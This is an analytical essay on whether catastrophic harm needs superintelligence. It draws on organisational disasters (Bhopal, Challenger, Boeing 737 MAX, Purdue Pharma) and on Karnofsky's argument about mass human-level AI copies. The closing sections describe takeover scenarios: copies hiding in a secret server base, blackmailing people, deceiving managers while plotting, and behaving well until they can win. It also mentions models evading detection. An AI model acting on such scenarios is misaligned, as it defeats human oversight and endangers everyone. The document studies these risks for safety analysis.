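# Does large-scale harm require superintelligence, or can capable but ordinary organisations cause it?

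## What the question asks, and the terms it depends on

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or the people and organisations that build and use them, will cause harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse. Among the researchers, company leaders and legislators who take this possibility seriously, some expect civilisation-scale damage only from superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. Others think a rich, badly managed organisation could do comparable damage with AI that is merely capable, and they point out that organisations have caused terrible disasters without AI. If only superintelligence can do such damage, the most important safeguard is control over whether and how anyone builds it. If ordinary organisations can do it too, the way companies and agencies run themselves today matters much more.

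### Necessity and comparative danger

The statement that large-scale harm "requires" superintelligence can mean two things. The necessity claim is that harm of a given size cannot happen without superintelligence. The comparative claim is that most of the danger of such harm comes from superintelligence, even if other things could also cause it. People easily confuse the two, and evidence that refutes the necessity claim may have no bearing on the comparative one.

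A single real case is enough to refute the claim that harm of a given size requires superintelligence. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and AI had no part in it. Bhopal shows that harm of that size does not require superintelligence, but it is no evidence that a badly run company could kill a hundred million people. It also does not refute the narrower claim that AI can do harm of this size only once it is superintelligent. Refuting that would take a case, or a good argument, that involves AI.

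The comparative claim depends on how one measures danger. In an invented example, ordinary organisations will cause ten disasters of 200 deaths each over some period, while superintelligence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The organisations are the greater worry if the measure is which disasters will probably happen. Multiplying probability by deaths makes superintelligence the greater danger, with eight million expected deaths against the organisations' 2,000. But if the chance were one in ten million, the expected deaths from superintelligence would fall to 800, and the organisations would be the greater danger on this measure too. The comparative claim therefore also depends on a probability that nobody can estimate from past frequencies, because no superintelligence has existed.

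We cannot use history to refute even the claim that superintelligence is necessary for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a counterexample, so the argument has to rest on how extinction could happen. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the route to extinction into five steps: a hazard, its effects in the world, their spread, the failure of attempts to intervene, and the failure of recovery. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI could badly disrupt society would not prove that it could wipe humanity out.

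### Three levels of harm

Much of the dispute turns on how large "large-scale" is, and the people in it use very different numbers.

*Large harm* is harm that society recovers from, starting at about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The lower limit comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025 to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in causing "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property damage above a billion dollars. Because the bill counts serious injuries as well as deaths, 51 serious injuries would meet the threshold even if nobody died.

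The definition also requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Superintelligence is not part of the definition. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the legislators added a finding that less advanced models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

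OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a higher threshold for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards before release or further development. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is near the top of the range of large harm as used here. OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property loss from one incident. The higher threshold may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

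*Global catastrophe* means harm to millions of people or to the working of civilisation, with recovery still possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophe, alongside severe disruption to the global social and political order. A catastrophe with that many deaths is tens of thousands of times deadlier than one that just crosses the Californian threshold. Two people who agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk may therefore mean harms as different in scale as a bad factory accident and a world war.

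*Existential catastrophe* is defined by permanence rather than size. In the most widely used definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a risk is existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord deliberately excludes new dark ages, though they would be terrible. A disaster that killed half of humanity could therefore fall outside the definition, and a permanent world dictatorship could meet it even if nobody died.

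But permanence is hard to establish. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime taking over the whole world with the help of AI. If an existential catastrophe is defined by what actually follows, nobody living just after the takeover could be sure that it was one, because the regime might not last. Greaves considers defining the term instead by the loss of *expected* value, which a person could in principle judge at the time. Under either definition, calling a danger existential is a claim about the chances of recovery, which a death toll alone cannot support.

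Researchers also disagree about how suddenly an existential catastrophe would happen. Ord takes it to be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller disruptions could each weaken institutions and markets a little, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The Californian definition would not cover such harm because it counts one incident at a time.

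### Superintelligence and roughly human-level AI

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. By this definition, a system that beats every human at chess, or at finding flaws in software, is not superintelligent if it is mediocre at strategy, and neither is a system that is only slightly better than the best humans in every domain. Some writers use a lower threshold. Kasirzadeh, for example, uses "artificial superintelligence" for capabilities that surpass human intelligence, without requiring that they greatly surpass it.

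Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under an hour. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. It could have thoughts that ordinary minds would not reach, however many of them worked on a problem or for however long.

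*Roughly human-level AI*, by contrast, is about as able as a skilled professional at most cognitive work, though it may run fast and in many copies. One copy of a competent engineer is not a superintelligence, but a million copies, each working at fifty times human speed and sharing what they learn, might well be one in Bostrom's speed or collective sense. This is so even though no single copy has an idea that a good engineer could not have. Some of the disagreement about whether human-level AI is "enough" is about whether to call those copies a superintelligence. It is sensible to call them one if together they greatly outperform the best humans in practically every field, but not if they mostly do a great deal of professional work very quickly.

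OpenAI's policy draws this distinction in its risk tiers for loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Frontier Governance Framework separates a model whose impact is broadly that of an expert human on long, complex tasks from one superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects. OpenAI expects even a model at the expert-human tier to be capable of reliably evading detection across a variety of tests. The company describes these tiers as exploratory. They are evidence of what it is preparing for, but they don't establish that an expert-level model would escape or do harm.

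*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. A *capability jump* is an increase in AI ability so large and fast that institutions can't adjust between one stage and the next. One possible cause is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. According to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one sign of this would be a full model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. *Tight coupling* means that a system's parts affect each other so quickly that there is little time to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Chin notes that this is true even when each component seems to work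 as intended.

### Conflicted and incompetent management

An *ordinary organisation* is a company, agency or state run by people with normal human limits, however rich or skilled it is. It can fail in two ways that need different remedies.

*Conflicted management* understands a danger but has reasons of money, status or rivalry to ignore it. For example, a chief executive might read a test report showing that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. She might understand the report fully but still release the model, because a competitor plans to launch the next day and her investors expect her to launch first.

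*Incompetent management* fails to see, understand or act on a danger that a well-run organisation would catch. At a second hypothetical company, monitoring software notices an AI agent copying passwords and sends an alert to the inbox of a team that the company dissolved in the spring. Nobody there wanted to hide anything, and any manager would have shut the agent down if they had known.

The chief executive needed someone with the power to stop her, and better training would not have helped. The second company needed working procedures and a person to answer the alarm. In real organisations the two problems occur together, often because leaders under commercial pressure cut the staff who would have noticed something was wrong. Chin also sorts risks by competence, but applies the word to the AI model, which is competent if it succeeds at something people do not want and incompetent if it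 fails at something they do. Incompetent managers could be in charge of a competent model, which is a worrying combination.

### Where the disagreement lies

Pairing each of the three levels of harm with each of three kinds of cause gives nine combinations. People agree about more of them than you would expect from such a heated debate.

| | Ordinary organisation alone | Organisation with roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence |
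|---|---|---|---|
| **Large harm** | Undisputed: it has happened many times | Possibility little disputed, likelihood disputed | Undisputed, if anyone builds one |
| **Global catastrophe** | Undisputed for states at war, disputed for companies | Disputed | Possibility little disputed, likelihood disputed |
| **Existential catastrophe** | Disputed | Disputed most sharply | Possibility widely accepted, likelihood disputed |

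A superintelligence would also have an organisation behind it, perhaps a badly managed one, so we need a test to separate harm that requires superintelligence from harm that an ordinary organisation can cause. The useful test is whether harm of the same size would have followed if the same managers had been running a less able system. If so, the harm did not require superintelligence.

Industrial disasters show that ordinary organisations can cause large harm. States have caused much more, as in the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people, and they have come close to causing worse by accident. Ord recounts how, on 27 October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the group's three other submarines, the consent of the captain and political officer would have been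 enough to fire. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one, and he refused. Ord thinks a launch would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war. Whether or not he is right, a capable organisation's safety depended that afternoon on which submarine Arkhipov was aboard. It is much less clear whether a *company* could do harm on that scale through bad management.

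The hardest arguments concern organisations that have roughly human-level AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, identifies Astra as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that such capabilities could lead to catastrophe if used against military or industrial systems. Astra's rating covers only one field, so it does not make the model a superintelligence. It does weaken the idea that dangerous capability arrives only with superintelligence, though it takes more than capability to cause a disaster.

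Writers take several positions on these disputed combinations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no more capable than humans could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold that superintelligence is the decisive danger and that building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Kasirzadeh focuses on the slow erosion of institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki treat organisational failure as a separate path to catastrophe, and argue that people can lose control of AI that does not surpass them in every field. Some writers reject the choice between superintelligence and ordinary organisations because they see a large corporation as already a kind of superintelligence.

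## How well-resourced organisations have caused disasters

Union Carbide, NASA, Boeing and Purdue Pharma all had money, expert staff and long experience in their industries, and all four caused large harm. The strongest case that ordinary organisations can cause large-scale harm starts with disasters like these, because their causes were so unremarkable. Managers put off a repair, relied on a backup that no longer worked, or preferred the account of the facts that kept a product on sale. Nobody needed unusual intelligence to do the damage, because the technology, such as forty tons of poisonous gas or a pill that doctors prescribed to millions of people, was already dangerous. If this is right, the harm an organisation can do depends heavily on the technology it handles, and a company with the same habits and a more dangerous technology could cause a bigger disaster.

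The sociologists Charles Perrow and Diane Vaughan explained how capable organisations cause disasters. Perrow looked at the design of the systems these organisations run, and Vaughan looked at how the people running those systems come to accept risks they would once have refused.

### Accidents that careful people cannot prevent

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* in 1984. The theory depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand.

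Small failures happen all the time in any large system. In a complex one, two of them will eventually combine in a way the designers did not foresee. The operators misread what is happening because their instruments and training prepared them for each failure separately. They have time to work it out if the system is loosely coupled, but in a tightly coupled system the trouble spreads while they are still trying to understand it, and their attempts to fix it may make it worse.

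According to the presidential commission that investigated it, the Three Mile Island accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance, and a tag on the control panel covered a light that would have shown this. Meanwhile, a relief valve stuck open. The panel light for that valve showed only that it had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

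Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, however rarely they happen. He thought society should abandon systems that could cause a catastrophe and could not be made simpler or more loosely coupled. For the rest, he recommended modular designs, which keep a failure in one part from spreading. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) adds that engineers can test modules one at a time but have to test an integrated system as a whole.

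The safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept the two properties but consider the conclusion too pessimistic. Perrow assumed that engineers make a system safer by adding backups, which add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling, and Dulac and colleagues point out that these measures are often cheaper and more effective than backups.

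The objection is a good one, so "unavoidable" is too strong a word for most systems. The danger remains, though, because complex and tightly coupled designs are popular for their efficiency, and avoiding them requires managers to choose a slower or less capable alternative. The cases that follow are largely about managers who had that choice.

### Bhopal, 1984

Perrow argued that management caused the Bhopal disaster, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, although complexity and coupling contributed. He distinguished these from normal accidents, in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), published when a new edition of Perrow's book appeared, nevertheless listed Bhopal and Challenger among the disasters that had borne out the book's warnings.

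The plant's history supports him. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, in which the Indian government held a 22% stake, made the pesticide Sevin at Bhopal. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the authorities had zoned the site for light industry and at first approved it only for mixing ingredients made elsewhere. Competition then led the company to make the ingredients on site as well, including methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* recounts that large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store MIC in big tanks.

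By 1984 demand for pesticide had collapsed and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July local managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale, but no buyer appeared and production continued. The plant had three defences against an MIC leak. A refrigeration unit kept the tank cool, a scrubber neutralised escaping gas, and a flare burned off what was left. On the night of 2 December none of them was working. Staff had drained the refrigeration unit to use its coolant elsewhere, the scrubber had been off for three weeks, and the flare had been out of action for three months.

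About a ton of water got into a tank holding forty tons of methyl isocyanate, apparently through a faulty valve. The mixture heated up, the pressure rose, and at around one in the morning a safety valve gave way and released the gas. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at 3,800, mostly in the slum next to the plant. Estimates for the first few days run as high as 10,000, with a further 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, and the families of the dead received an average of $2,200.

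The parent company knew that such a reaction was possible. On 11 September 1984, less than three months before the Bhopal leak, an internal memo warned of a "runaway reaction" in the MIC tanks at the factory's sister plant in West Virginia, and of a response too slow to prevent disaster. Congressman Henry Waxman later released the memo, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*. *Rethinking Bhopal*, an engineering analysis of the disaster, adds that the safety survey behind the warning had described water leaking into a tank as a possible trigger, and that the company had built the Bhopal factory from the West Virginia blueprints. This is good evidence of what people at headquarters understood, but weaker evidence of what the managers in Bhopal knew, since they may never have seen the survey.

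The management of Union Carbide's Bhopal plant had a conflict of interest and was also incompetent. The plant was losing money, and running it without its safety equipment saved some. The local government knew of safety problems but did not want to burden a large employer. But even a purely selfish company would have wanted to avoid the disaster. Union Carbide knew how to handle methyl isocyanate, because it ran a sister plant to much higher standards, but it failed to make sure that Bhopal met them.

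### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Building a replacement cost NASA about $1.7 billion, and the accident counts as large harm because of that cost rather than its death toll. It matters here mainly because investigators thoroughly documented the decisions behind it.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, disagreed, and the design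 stayed the same.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called what happened next *normalisation of deviance*. It is a five-step loop in which a sign of danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the shuttle returns safely, the damage it survived becomes the standard for judging the next sign of danger. Nobody has to propose lowering the standard, because each decision departs only slightly from the one before.

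The standard for the O-rings originally allowed no erosion, since neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, and managers did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight. After two more joints were damaged in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so NASA accepted erosion as a normal part of flying, with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 one ring eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, said NASA was playing "a kind of Russian roulette"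 by continuing to fly.

The last chance to stop the Challenger launch came the night before, when the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal, and no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. Engineers at Thiokol, the motor contractor, advised against launching below that temperature. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice. Thiokol's managers left the conference call for half an hour. One of them asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Lund later testified that he had been trying to prove the motor would fail, when the contractor's job had always been to prove it would work. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed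 its position "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA's launch director and its most senior shuttle officials never heard about the argument, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

The participants also missed a danger that they could have seen by graphing data they already had. They looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern, but left out the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

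Vaughan at first expected to find a story of "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading the archives. NASA's managers had consistently followed their own procedures, and the engineers did not have enough data to win the argument. The warnings also look more conspicuous in hindsight than they were. Dulac and colleagues note that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and that at any time over 3,000 of them were flying on waivers. The O-rings were one worry among thousands, and a senior NASA official testified that the boosters had seemed one of the least worrying parts of the programme.

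Vaughan is persuasive that the years of drift were incompetent management by intelligent and mostly well-meaning people. Her account fits the final evening less well. Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers after an important customer had complained, which is more naturally described as conflicted management.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model that was selling very well. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, MCAS did the same to an Ethiopian Airlines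 flight after another faulty sensor reading, and the crash killed 157. The two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing about $20 billion.

Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had learned in 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis nevertheless assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The company later made the software much more powerful. It also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know that it existed.

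Boeing had a financial reason for that omission. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if it broke that promise. Having to teach pilots about a new system would have put the promise at risk. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still allowed the planes to fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

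This was again a mixture of conflict and incompetence. The decision to keep pilots uninformed reflected conflict, though it is uncertain how far up the company that conflict went. When Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, the Justice Department blamed two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. A jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. Relying on one sensor was bad engineering that Boeing, after decades of building airliners, should have caught.

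### Purdue Pharma and slow harm

Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by the Sackler family, began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The company's sales staff told doctors that the tablet's slow release of the drug made it less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids. Annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, according to a 2009 study by the physician Art Van Zee. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to a federal felony, admitting that some of its supervisors and employees had made these claims with intent to defraud or mislead.

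In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies. It admitted that for about ten years after its first plea, it had kept marketing opioids to more than a hundred prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of supplying the illegal market. The Sacklers took roughly $10 billion out of the company over much the same period.

The number of deaths Purdue caused is hard to estimate. More than 700,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2022, but many of them had taken heroin or illegally made fentanyl, and other companies also sold opioids aggressively. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment studied by the economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell in a 2022 paper. When OxyContin launched in 1996, five states required doctors to fill in triplicate forms to prescribe drugs like it, and Purdue seems to have marketed it less there. Those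 states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as the others in the years that followed. Their overdose death rates had been higher than other states' before the launch but grew much more slowly afterwards, and the difference was still visible twenty years later. The economists concluded that OxyContin's introduction and marketing explain a substantial share of the deaths. Even a small share of 700,000 would make Purdue's harm many times greater than Boeing's.

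Purdue's management was conflicted, and incompetence explains very little of what it did. The company did harm through selling, which it was good at. Unlike in the other cases, the harm was spread over time. A crash or a gas leak gets everyone's attention at once, but overdoses happen one at a time, in different towns and under different doctors, so there is never a single moment when someone has to stop production. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it would not cover this kind of catastrophe.

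### The extension to AI developers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made an early attempt to apply this history to AI. They divide the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, a competitive race, organisational risks, and rogue AIs that people cannot control. Organisational risks are accidents, which they treat separately because an accident could happen even if nobody meant harm, nobody was racing and the AI had no goals of its own. A developer might introduce a disastrous bug, let a dangerous model leak or be stolen, or build a harmful model for research and find that it is worse than expected.

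The *Challenger* disaster involved some competitive pressure, although *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses it as its main historical example of a disaster without any, because the space race with the Soviet Union was largely over. Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, was afraid of displeasing NASA, and one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned six months earlier that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. A better example, also in the paper, is the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Poor maintenance and a procedural failure led to at least 66 deaths, at a state facility with no commercial rivals. Organisational risk can therefore exist without competitive pressure, though companies will usually face both.

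AI development fits Perrow's first condition, interactive complexity, rather well. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that engineers understand nuclear reactors far better than they understand neural networks, whose abilities often surprise the people who train them. They mention an incident at OpenAI in which a coding mistake reversed the reward signal for a model that was supposed to write pleasant text. According to OpenAI's 2019 account, reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed a second setting, which kept the model's language natural. Together, the two changes had an effect nobody had predicted, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as obscene as possible. It went on doing so all night because the researchers were asleep.

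The incident did no harm, because the model was an experiment and nothing depended on it. Tight coupling, the second condition, fits only some of what AI developers do. Training a large model can take months, during which engineers can stop, go back to a saved copy and try again, and a company can postpone a release. Coupling becomes tighter once many copies of a model are working on connected computers, because the copies share the same flaws and may act faster than anyone can check. A leaked model is worse still, because nobody can recall the copies. But much of this depends on choices about permissions, approvals and the speed of a rollout. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that a mistake can be corrected, and AI developers could leave themselves similar room. Perrow's favourite remedy is harder to apply inside the model, because developers train a neural network as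 a whole and cannot simply test its parts separately.

Vaughan's mechanism may be the more worrying of the two for AI, since it needs only repeated anomalies that do no visible harm and some pressure to carry on. For example, a developer's model might disobey instructions in one test out of a thousand. The company investigates, releases the model, and nothing bad happens. The next model disobeys in three tests out of a thousand, which seems close to what users have already experienced, and the third disobeys in eight. Reviewers would object if they compared the third model with the company's original standard, but they are discussing whether it is much worse than the second.

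Union Carbide's managers had no reason to think that draining the refrigeration unit made their plant safer, but managers may also misjudge whether a change improves safety. *Organizational Risks*, an online version of the same chapter by Hendrycks and colleagues, points out that training a model to please its users reduces offensive output, a common measure of safety, but also makes the model more capable. A company's safety scores could therefore improve while the overall danger increased.

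### How far the cases reach

Each of these disasters had limits. The gas at Bhopal spread over part of one city and then dispersed. NASA grounded the shuttle after *Challenger*, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. The opioid epidemic was far deadlier, but it was centred on one country and unfolded over decades, so governments had time to respond, even if they responded badly. A danger that copied itself, or that spread worldwide before anyone noticed, would not have these limits. The four cases therefore show that ordinary organisations can cause large harm, but they provide little evidence about whether a company could cause a global catastrophe.

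These cases also provide little evidence of how likely such harm is, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Investigators who start from a disaster will nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. To estimate the risk, one would also need to count the chemical plants that ran with broken safety equipment and never leaked, and the organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades with few serious accidents. Dulac and colleagues argue for comparing accident rates for a given activity over a given period. Aviation has good enough records to do this, but nobody yet has a comparable rate for AI developers, who have been building highly capable systems for only a few years.

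## The view that roughly human-level AI is enough

The disasters at Bhopal and Boeing had limits partly because nobody can quickly copy a chemical plant or an airliner. AI is software, so anyone who has the files can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Holden Karnofsky builds on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He takes seriously the idea that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by outthinking it, but he believes that AI no cleverer than people could do it by outnumbering them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

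Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win. He leaves why AI would have that goal to later essays. If he is right that roughly human-level AI could win, an existential catastrophe does not require superintelligence, but he does not estimate in this argument how likely one is.

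### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so a developer that has just finished training one has enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky imagines that in about 2036 a company trains a system that can do any intellectual task a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He adapted his figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing such a system would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 computing operations in total, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to run:

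10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is roughly 317 million years. The computing used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same hardware could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months, the hardware must have been four times as powerful and could run nearly 1.3 billion.

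Karnofsky's comparisons are accurate. His figure of 317 million copies is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces with their reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. It may even understate the labour available, because a copy working at human speed around the clock would put in 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. At that rate, 317 million copies could do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

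However, this result depends heavily on the ratio of the computing needed for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be only 32 million. Human-level AI may also need far less training than Karnofsky assumed. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a ten-thousandth of his figure. If a model trained at that threshold were human-level and still needed 10^14 operations per second to run, the training hardware could run only about 32,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of a large company, which few people would expect to be able to defeat humanity.

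Karnofsky would answer that the first copies are only a starting point. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, which might take the population into the billions. A developer may also own much more hardware than it used for one training run. But someone has to supply the computing power for this growth, and its price may rise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has shared in his newsletter an argument that computing could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems need so much of it.

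Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects similar numbers. He has written of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported his figure as the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says this country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Fifty million minds at ten times human speed would do the work of 500 million. But this is a forecast by someone who builds such systems, and it does not measure what a human-level copy costs to run. Amodei's geniuses are also much more capable than Karnofsky's remote workers, and together they might well be a superintelligence.

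### From outnumbering people to overpowering them

Karnofsky thinks a hostile population of AI copies would need an "AI headquarters", a base where they could run without people switching off the servers. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting buildings and servers for them. Or they might exploit security flaws in a company's servers, so that its managers saw hundreds of millions of copies working hard on profitable projects while the copies were doing something else. From the base they could make money by trading, develop biological weapons, build robots and break into other computer systems. Copies elsewhere in the economy would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as rebels do before a civil war.

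In this scenario, it is mostly companies that make AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Karnofsky thinks restraint would be dangerous too. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, a single escaped copy could rent some of the others and multiply with little competition. He describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman.

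Karnofsky calls this part of his argument speculative, and it is much weaker than the arithmetic. More copies provide more labour, but they also make secrecy harder. A plot that involves millions of copies can fail if engineers catch one, and since the copies are alike, what the engineers learn from it will help them find the others.

The copies would also share blind spots. Suppose ten people check a plan, and each has a 30% chance of missing its fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. Ten copies of one AI system that all make the same mistakes will miss it 30% of the time, and so will ten million copies. Different instructions and information would make the copies differ somewhat, and they could test their plans in practice. Their similarity might also be an advantage, as one reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*,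 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in reply. The reader said copies could work together far more coherently than any corporation and share what they know much faster than people can. Shared blind spots probably matter most for plans that must work the first time, such as a takeover, and much less for searching a million programs for security flaws, where a copy that fails can try another program.

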